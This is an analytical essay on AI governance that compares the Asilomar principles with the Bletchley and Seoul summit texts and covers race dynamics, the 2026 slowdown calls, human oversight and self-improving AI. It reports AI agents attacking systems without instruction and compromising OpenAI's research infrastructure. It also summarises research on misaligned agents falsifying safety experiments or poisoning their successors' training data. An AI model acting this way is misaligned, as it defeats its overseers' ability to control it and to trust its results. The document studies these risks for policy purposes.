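Two careful teams get 50 each. If only one team skips the safety work, it always wins the race, which is worth 150, but loses everything half the time, so it averages 75 and the careful team gets nothing. If both skip it, they split the 150 and face the same 50% risk, so each averages 37.5. Each team scores more by skipping the work, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and average 37.5 each, when they could have had 50.

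If *s* is the speed gain and *p* is the risk of disaster, two careful teams do better than two careless ones when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. For a speed gain of 1.5, that is a risk above 33%. But careful development spreads through a population of competing teams only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% for the same speed gain. Between 33% and 78%, competition favours carelessness even though all the teams would do better if they were careful.

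Within that range, a promise to be careful would work only above 67%, where a team that trusts its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. Below that, the team would gain by breaking its promise.

Han and colleagues also simulated a population of 100 teams that tended to imitate the most successful teams. At a risk of 90%, the corner-cutters disappeared. At 75%, they made up 81% of the population in the long run, even though they had a 50% chance of getting caught in each round. Getting caught cost them only that round's sales, which were trivial compared with the prize.

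A penalty that could take away the prize would change the result. In the example with a 50% risk, suppose an inspector had an even chance of catching and disqualifying a team that cut corners. Against a careful rival, that team's average would fall from 75 to 37.5, less than the 50 it could get by being careful. Making safety work quicker would help much less. If skipping it made a team only 1.1 times as fast, careful development would still need a risk of about 70% to spread, because even a small lead wins the whole prize.

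A longer race makes cooperation easier. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize matters little compared with the income from each round, and a team can protect itself by starting carefully and then copying its rival's previous move. With the paper's figures for sales and safety costs, this strategy outperforms corner-cutting once the risk passes 25%, even without outside monitoring, but it only works if each team can see what the other did. Extra competitors make a short race more dangerous because a single corner-cutter can win it.

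Nobody has measured these quantities for a real laboratory, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism. The model also leaves out harm to people outside the race. At a risk of 20%, two careless teams average 60 points each and two careful ones 50, so cutting corners is the better outcome in the model, and the paper warns against over-regulation in such cases. Being careful becomes the better outcome if the harm to outsiders from a disaster would exceed about two-thirds of the value of the prize. The disasters that worried people at Asilomar would do far more harm than that.

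### Doubts about policing the principle

Researchers were already pointing out the difficulty seven months after the conference, in comments that Conn (2017) collected for FLI in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* Susan Craw, a professor of AI, supported the principle but thought it would be "quite difficult to police" unless people accepted it. In the two-team example, a team that accepts the principle gets nothing if its rival does not.

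The philosopher Susan Schneider expected trouble from countries and companies with "a stake in secrecy". Secrecy would also make the copying strategy fail, because a team can't respond to corner-cutting it doesn't know about. Patrick Lin wanted to develop a shared research culture first, since AI researchers come from many fields and lack cohesion. That might take years, and the culture would also have to reach the executives and investors who set deadlines.

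They also disagreed about why anyone would cut corners. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, called it "an act of selfishness" and thought people would do it only if they believed they would get a disproportionate share of the benefits of racing. Elon Musk, whom Conn also quotes, said that companies "kind of have to race" or a competitor would crush them. Both motives appear in the example. A team facing a careful rival cuts corners to get 75 instead of 50, and a team facing a careless one does it to avoid getting nothing. The difference matters because a team with the second motive would welcome an agreement it could trust.

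John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE questioned whether there was a conflict. He argued that a company that cuts corners on safety is "also cutting innovation", and that careful work leads to better products and more trust. If he is right, companies need little persuading to work carefully. His argument is more convincing for faults that customers notice than for rare catastrophes, because customers can't check for that risk before buying.

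### What governments told developers instead

No summit text mentions competition between developers, racing or corner-cutting. The closest phrase in the Bletchley Declaration is "the acceleration of investment in technology", which governments gave as one reason why it was "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI. They treated investment as shortening the time available for research, but did not say that it might also create risk by pushing companies to hurry.

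The declaration also has a sentence on cooperation, which ends "companies, civil society and academia will need to work together". This cooperation is between groups, and companies are only one of them. Two rival laboratories could meet this requirement by each working closely with a ministry and a university, without telling each other anything. The "multi-stakeholder collaboration" in the Seoul Declaration is also between groups.

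In other passages, governments encouraged more competition. The ministers in Seoul promised to make it easier for start-ups and small firms to get AI resources, and described prioritising investment as part of their role. There are good reasons for this, including stopping a few large companies from dominating. But these policies bring in more competitors, and no summit text deals with how competitors should treat one another.

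Before the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute told governments in its recommendations, *UK AI Safety Summit*, that major companies were "locked in an arms race". It asked for binding laws requiring companies to prove that their experiments were safe before developing advanced systems, and for a global agency to set safety standards. It also supplied a draft declaration for governments to sign.

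The governments advised developers on other matters, so they could also have advised them not to compete at the expense of safety. One defence of the omission is that principle 5 addresses teams of developers, while a summit declaration is an agreement between states, and companies did make their own promises in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But at Bletchley the governments asked developers for safety testing and for openness about plans to control dangerous capabilities. In the Ministerial Statement, which the Australian government reprints, ministers encouraged developers to consider their use of energy and other resources, and encouraged companies to adopt "low-power AI chips" and run environmentally friendly data centres.

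A better defence is that governments were addressing the same problem in a different way. If every company has to pass the same tests, none gains time by skipping them, and the companies don't need to agree among themselves. The ministers planned to work together on "safety testing guidelines", which could become such tests. But companies can ignore guidelines, so the incentive to cut corners remains until some government makes them compulsory.

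Competition law may also have played a part, since governments that punish competitors for making certain agreements have reason to be careful about urging them to agree. No public record shows that negotiators considered this in 2023 or 2024, but by 2026 competition law had become a serious obstacle.

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) cited principle 20, but its main demand, a six-month pause, is closer to principle 5. It described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked for a pause that included all key developers and that outsiders could verify. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and other outside experts would audit the protocols. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

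This partly answered Craw's doubt about policing, since it relied on verification and government power as well as goodwill. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's view that leading developers might "at some point" need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models, and said that point had arrived.

By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. Musk, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Greene and The Anh Han, the first author of the race model. The list of prominent signatories includes a few DeepMind researchers but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Despite signing the letter, Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. He had argued in 2017 that companies which stayed out of the race would not survive.

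In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that the proposal "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so in his view studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a strong argument about alignment research but a weaker reply to the letter, whose signatories had suggested a use for the time. Laboratories can agree on testing rules and auditors before they have a dangerous model to test.

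### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In that essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei himself called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI was now speeding up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

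His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

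The second step includes what principle 5 calls for, but Amodei also wanted companies to agree on how fast they work. Companies could follow principle 5 just by agreeing on which tests a model must pass.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported for Axios that the four biggest AI laboratories had responded by endorsing slower development within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company is now SpaceXAI, agreed publicly. In July, employees of several AI companies had already asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

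Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. In an earlier report, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) doubted that companies with so much money at stake would hold back, especially if they were unsure about their competitors. But he noted that OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Companies do sometimes wait without an agreement, so the zero in the two-team example is too low for a market in which a company can delay briefly without losing everything.

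The outside evaluators would help with the problem of secrecy by letting companies learn whether their competitors were keeping their promises. But in the model, copying a rival's behaviour works only when the race is long, and Amodei thinks little time is left. Han and colleagues concluded that outside incentives such as rewards and sanctions are necessary in a short race. They also warned that announcing that human-level AI is imminent might speed up the race and make teams less careful. Anthropic did ask for sanctions. Its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing and allow the government to block unsafe models, and Amodei made legislative proposals in November.

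Critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's plan would concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead can benefit when everyone slows down, so it should not set the pace. That is a good reason to let someone else decide, but it does not show that a slowdown would fail to reduce the risk.

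Amodei also argues that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian powers may end up controlling it. Greene's account leaves out this reason for building AI. Someone who believes it can race for what they see as the public good. An agreement among American companies would not remove that motive, so Amodei needs the third step, which is the hardest of the three to verify.

### The antitrust suit and the waiver debate

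On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported on the case for the Associated Press. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. The plaintiffs say the companies made such an agreement, largely through the essay and the public replies to it on 12 September, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country.

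The plaintiffs object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company that decides on its own to slow down, or to companies that ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. In their view, a competitive market produces both responsibility and genuine progress. Principle 5 passes the negation test because these plaintiffs believe, partly for the sake of safety, that rivals should not cooperate in this way. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

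The case is difficult to prove because courts usually require evidence of an agreement, and rivals who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. The economic argument also has a gap. The plaintiffs would let each company slow down alone, which is the choice that puts a company at the greatest competitive disadvantage. Customers could reward a careful company if they could recognise one, but they have little information about a model's worst risks, and much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

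Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, writing that the government did not need to take part in talks between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman shared the aim and welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

The debate over exemptions had begun before the essay. In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They were concerned that a company's lawyers may advise against a harmless meeting if it is unclear how a court would see it. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense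 bill*.

There was opposition from several directions:

- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and for antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
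- The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* records.
- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse", though they also proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

President Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". The United States had agreed to all four summit texts under a previous president, so his opposition does little to explain why negotiators left out principle 5. But it shows that a government can now actively oppose the kind of cooperation the principle recommends.

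The disagreement is partly about what the companies want permission to do. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, while Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model takes nothing away from customers. Agreeing to delay new models makes customers wait for a better product, and could make it harder or easier for new competitors to catch up, depending on the terms. An agreement to delay carries much more legal risk, and principle 5 requires only something like sharing safety methods.

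Existing law may already allow much of the first kind. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and that several existing legal routes offer some protection. In November a business group asked antitrust experts, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), about competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. One answer offered was that such companies need no exemption, because existing law can already recognise genuine cooperation on safety. The experts also considered whether regulators should give clearer guidance.

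According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000. They could use the new version to explain which kinds of joint safety work are lawful, without new legislation. But guidelines do not bind courts, so companies that agreed to slow down together could still face a suit like the one in California.

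## Human control and limits on self-improving AI

Competition also gives AI companies a reason to hand their own research to AI systems, which work fast and at all hours. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that market pressure could lead companies to delegate most of their software research to AI agents and lose effective oversight of it. Governments changed the three Asilomar principles relevant to this risk: 10 on alignment, 16 on human control and 22 on AI that improves or copies itself.

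### Human values and human intent

Under Asilomar principle 10, developers should design highly autonomous AI so that they can be sure its goals and behaviour will match human values for as long as it operates. The Bletchley Declaration mentions alignment only in naming sources of risk, one of which is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It refers to human "intent" rather than "values", and it does not ask anyone to design systems in a particular way, though it does encourage developers to be open about their plans for preventing "issues of control".

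A system aligned with human intent follows the wishes of the person instructing it. If a landlord asks it to raise the income from his flats as far as the law allows, it will do so, and give weight to the tenants' interests only if he cares about them. A system aligned with human values would have to give those interests some weight whatever he wanted. The governments did cover deliberate harm, since the same sentence also mentions "intentional misuse", but the change from values to intent leaves out people who suffer from a lawful instruction given without malice.

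A tester can check intent by asking the landlord what he meant, but nobody can settle what humanity values that way, as Hibbard complained in 2017. China and the United States could both accept "intent" without agreeing on whose values an AI system should follow, although no public record shows that negotiators chose the word for that reason.

Some researchers at Asilomar also had something close to intent in mind. Anca Dragan, then at Berkeley, told the Future of Life Institute that robots would not revolt but would "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do", so people had to specify the world they really wanted. She worried about the gap between an instruction and what the speaker meant. Francesca Rossi of IBM thought the principle should also cover systems that leave the final decision to a human, and she wanted that human to be sure the system shared their values. On her reading,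 "human values" can mean the values of one user. Journalists now combine intent and values. Fortune (2026), for example, explained alignment as making models follow human intentions and adhere to human values.

In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark treated getting a machine to learn, adopt and retain goals as a separate problem from deciding whose goals it should have. He wanted both solved before anyone built superintelligence. The governments at Bletchley addressed only the first, technical problem.

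In Seoul, ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of models with highly advanced abilities to act on their own. This is firmer than the Bletchley wording because it is about prevention, but the ministers did not specify what models should be aligned with. Leaders used "align" only in the Statement of Intent, about their own policies, and did not mention the alignment of AI systems.

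The loss of "assured" and "throughout their operation" may matter more than the loss of "values". A Cambridge researcher pointed out in CSER's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* that safety guarantees are exceptionally hard to establish for systems that can take many kinds of action in open-ended settings, and that key aspects of alignment remain "under-defined", which makes it hard for developers to give assurances about them. In 2026 a Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes described the same difficulty, saying that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

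An AI that improves itself makes this even harder. Tegmark pointed out that people often give up their childhood goals, and that a machine's goals might also change as it became more intelligent. He thought nobody yet knew how to build a self-improving AI that would keep human-friendly goals forever, or whether it was possible. Principle 10 covers such a change, but no summit text mentions it.

### Choosing whether to delegate

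Under Asilomar principle 16, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to achieve goals that humans have chosen. The summit texts do not address whether to delegate. The Bletchley Declaration lists "appropriate human oversight" among ten subjects that need attention, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement mentions "meaningful human oversight" twice. The two texts that leaders adopted in Seoul do not mention oversight.

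Oversight starts after somebody has delegated a decision. Suppose a welfare office is considering letting an AI system decide disability claims. Under Principle 16, the office can refuse, or use the system only to sort the paperwork. Under the summit wording, it can install the system and appoint an official to check its decisions. If the official has two minutes for each claim and almost never disagrees, a government could still call that oversight "appropriate". "Meaningful" might rule it out, but ministers did not define the word, and in paragraph 1.4 of their statement they asked only for "the capacity for" such oversight, which an organisation can have without using.

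Principle 16 does not specify which humans should decide whether to delegate to AI. If the managers of the welfare office hand every claim to the system, humans have chosen to delegate, even though the claimants had no say. The principle also does not require any decision to be left to people.

Participants in a Bletchley roundtable on loss of control did say that some decisions should not be left to AI. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the discussion on 1 November 2023. It was one of the summit's roundtables for representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the discussion and includes the sentence "There are decisions that should not be handed to an AI system", but gives no example.

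The participants thought that people could control the models of 2023 fairly easily, because the models needed human prompts, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. They expected later models to improve in all these respects. They did not think existing models posed an existential risk, but they found too little evidence to rule one out for future models that were misaligned, misused or badly controlled. They suggested that restricting or even pausing some aspects of frontier development might be suitable while safety research continued, but that this would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round the rules. In a separate roundtable on research, scientists proposed off switches that nobody could remove.

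None of this is in the Bletchley Declaration, but the omission proves little because officials had settled nearly all of the text before the delegations arrived, too early for the roundtables to affect it. Britain published the roundtable summaries as chair of the summit, not as government policy, and they do not show which participants supported which point. The Seoul ministers had six months to consider the idea that some decisions should stay with people, and they again wrote only about oversight. The Seoul omission is better evidence that governments either preferred oversight or could not agree on which decisions to reserve for people.

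### How AI could speed up its own development

Under Principle 22, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

In the opening of *Life 3.0*, which Nautilus reprinted, Tegmark quotes the mathematician I. J. Good on how machines could cause what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design even better ones.

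Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a team takes 12 months to build a system that does AI research twice as fast. If each further doubling needs the same amount of work, the next takes 6 months, the one after that takes 3, and any number of doublings fit within the first 24 months. But if each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels out the extra speed and every doubling takes 12 months, which is fast progress but leaves people time to respond.

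Tegmark opens his book with a story about an intelligence explosion, which he defines in his glossary as recursive self-improvement that rapidly leads to superintelligence. In the story, a small team sets an AI called Prometheus to work on programming AI systems. Within five hours, Prometheus has redesigned itself four times and become better than people at that task. Over the following months, it takes control of the news media and then of the world.

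Tegmark also argued that with more powerful technology, safety work has to come before anything goes wrong. People have usually made technology safe by learning from accidents. They invented fire, for example, and came up with fire extinguishers and fire departments after suffering from it. This works as long as no single accident does more harm than all the benefits are worth. Relying on trial and error would be particularly dangerous in a fast cycle of self-improvement, because the next system might be running before anyone had understood the last one's mistakes.

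The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review of the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that technology has mostly advanced gradually and that leading teams have usually been only modestly ahead. He thought Tegmark assumed, without much argument, that some simple design makes a machine better at everything without much practice at anything in particular. Human students, by contrast, struggle to apply what they learned in a lecture to a slightly different exam question. Hanson also wrote that a team with a fast enough method could stay ahead of everyone else, but that this does not make such a method likely to exist.

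Hanson has so far been right about the teams. The leading companies are large and use enormous amounts of computing power, and none is far ahead of the others. But Tegmark's argument for caution requires AI that can do AI research, not a secret team with a five-hour breakthrough. By 2026, companies were measuring how much of that research their systems did.

### What the Seoul ministers kept of principle 22

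The Bletchley Declaration mentions neither self-improvement nor self-replication, and its phrase "issues of control" covers them only if read very broadly. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is more specific. In paragraph 1.4, ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, citing "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" as one example. The UK government used the same example when it announced the statement.

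Paragraph 1.4 therefore covers copying, as principle 22 does, but mostly leaves out improvement. "Adaptation" could include a model rewriting its own code, but it could also mean only that a model adjusts to the computer it has moved to. The paragraph does not mention one generation of AI building a better one. Its example is also limited to cases without human approval, so it does not apply when a company knowingly uses its current model to build the next. Principle 22 requires strict measures whether or not anyone gave permission.

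The ministers' wording in paragraph 1.4 is broader than principle 22 in one way, because it covers what a model can do or tends to do, whatever its designers intended. Principle 22 covers systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves, so a strict reading would exclude a general coding model that turned out to be able to copy itself, while paragraph 1.4 would include it. The coding agents that now speed up AI research are also general tools, so "designed to" would be a serious weakness if anyone tried to apply the Asilomar principle as a rule.

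The Asilomar principles also set out strict measures that developers must adopt, whereas ministers recognised that a severe risk "could be posed", which requires no action from a government. The ministers added that misalignment must be prevented and that more data was needed. They said they would work with developers on "appropriate safeguards" and planned to identify thresholds for severe risk, but no government promised to control self-improving or self-copying systems.

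Paragraph 1.2 contains another limit, as ministers recognised their role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. A company can use a new model for its own research months before releasing it to customers, or without ever releasing it. Clymer and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the British and American institutes assessed models only before external release and could not track those that companies used internally. On outside evaluations, ministers referred more broadly to models "developed in our jurisdictions", which could include internal ones.

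Ministers did not name self-improvement as a danger in the statement, but their governments were more interested in it than this omission suggests. According to Clymer and colleagues, the British and American institutes were already testing abilities relevant to automated AI research. The institutes also listed the rapid pace of change in AI development among the risks in a joint 2024 report. Evaluators generally study such abilities, and a model's ability to copy itself, by giving the model parts of the task in a closed environment and recording how far it gets.

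### The Beijing red line

Ten weeks before the Seoul summit, a group of scientists agreed on a stricter rule at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It was the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western experts. The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that could copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, which is the part of principle 22 that the Seoul ministers left out.

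| | Principle 22 | Beijing statement | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Yes, if it could be rapid | Yes | Yes |
| Improvement | Yes, if it could be rapid | Yes, including building new systems | Only "adaptation" |
| If humans approve | Strict measures still apply | Allowed | Not given as an example of risk |
| Consequence | Strict safety and control measures | No system should be able to do it | Ministers recognise a possible severe risk |

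The Beijing participants also proposed ways to enforce their red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size, and access to world markets would depend on meeting common standards. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. A later IDAIS statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, called for developers to demonstrate this to their national authorities.

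The phrase "explicit human approval" appears in both the Beijing statement and paragraph 1.4, but no source shows that the drafters in Seoul used the Beijing text. Both groups could have taken the phrase from other safety researchers. They may also have been connected through UK government officials, who were among the Beijing statement's 24 signatories according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, since Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, reports that they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. The organisers claim no influence on Seoul, and China did not agree to the Ministerial Statement.

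The red line also leaves open what counts as approval. A manager who clicks a button once a week, without understanding what the AI has changed, has given explicit approval. Clymer and colleagues, who included researchers at Tsinghua and Fudan universities as well as Western organisations, tried to fill this gap after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They proposed four minimum safeguards:

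- Developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested and why they consider them safe, even when AI does much of the work.
- They should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission.
- They should quickly tell their own government about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes from AI-accelerated research.
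- They should protect their software from theft, including by the AI systems themselves.

The safeguard on understanding comes closest to defining meaningful oversight. The group advised developers not to rely on AI to judge safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. An agent with misaligned goals could falsify a safety experiment or slip harmful material into the data used to train its successor. A human could then approve the new model based on false results.

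### How much AI research AI now does

The table combines internal measurements that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. Anthropic's figures come from *When AI builds itself* (June), and OpenAI's come from *Research acceleration* (September). Claude is Anthropic's family of models.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code at Anthropic written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
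| Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% six months earlier | 76% in May 2026 |
| How much faster Claude could make the code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
| Working time of AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation, per human workday | Less than one workday before June 2026 | 3.1 workdays in mid-August 2026 |

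For comparison, a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make that training code four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so a 52-fold gain on this test does not mean that the company can train its real models 52 times as fast. Its engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

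Clymer and colleagues proposed a threshold for a company whose AI agents do most of its research and engineering. The company reaches it when giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. If that estimate is right, losing AI would cut output by 75%, while losing half the staff would cut it by about 50%. Anthropic believes the real gain was somewhat below fourfold, but any gain above twofold would put it over the threshold. By this rough calculation, Anthropic had reached the threshold less than a year after the group proposed it.

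This is still not full recursive self-improvement, because people choose what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, the figure was 64%. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' ideas were better only about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents produced. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

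The work left to people limits the speed of the whole process. Under Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times as fast. Suppose AI does 80% of research work 50 times as fast as people did, and people do the other 20% at their old speed. Research as a whole then goes about 4.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could not raise this above 5.

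Human judgement therefore slows the work, and so does human checking. Anthropic found that human review of code had become a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. The extra checking is useful, but it is worrying that when oversight is the slowest part of the work, a company that wants to go faster has a reason to let AI do the overseeing too. People could retain the Seoul ministers' "capacity for meaningful human oversight" while using it less and less.

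Both companies hope that AI will also speed up alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on the safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

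On the other side of the argument, Anthropic writes that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as the models build their successors, becoming more common and less well understood. OpenAI admits that it has not yet worked out how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and with aligned systems, but it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

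OpenAI also had to impose strict controls on its own research. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Principle 22 would require controls on particular systems, and OpenAI's experience suggests that such controls can make those systems safer without slowing the company's research much.

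### Proposals to control the pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of progress moving faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

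Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures. An early tally had 546 from Anthropic (about a tenth of its employees), 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Dragan, who had explained principle 10 for FLI in 2017 and now leads work on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the researchers' central concerns was how self-improvement and misalignment might interact.

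The letter has a more modest aim than principle 22. Participants at Asilomar wrote that strict measures must apply, which implied that such measures existed. Nine years later, people who build the systems wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace development. Anthropic's June essay explained part of the difficulty. Several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The companies would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

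Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter too soft. He doubted that security measures would work against self-improving superintelligent machines, and he asked how more oversight would solve the problem. Mowshowitz shared much of his alarm but defended the vague wording because it let people who disagreed about the size of the danger all sign. FLI's 90% rule had a similar effect at Asilomar.

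In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to work together to prevent a catastrophe. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to do so.

Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wanted legislation to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

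The waiting period is the part closest to principle 22, because it acts directly on the cycle of self-improvement. In the example where each doubling takes half as long as the last, the intervals shrink from 12 months to 6, to 3 and eventually to days. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before each new model could contribute to its successor would limit such steps to about four to six a year, however fast the AI worked. The wait would not limit the size of each step, and it would bind only companies within reach of the law. But it would give outsiders a fixed time to test a model before it influenced the next one.

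On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

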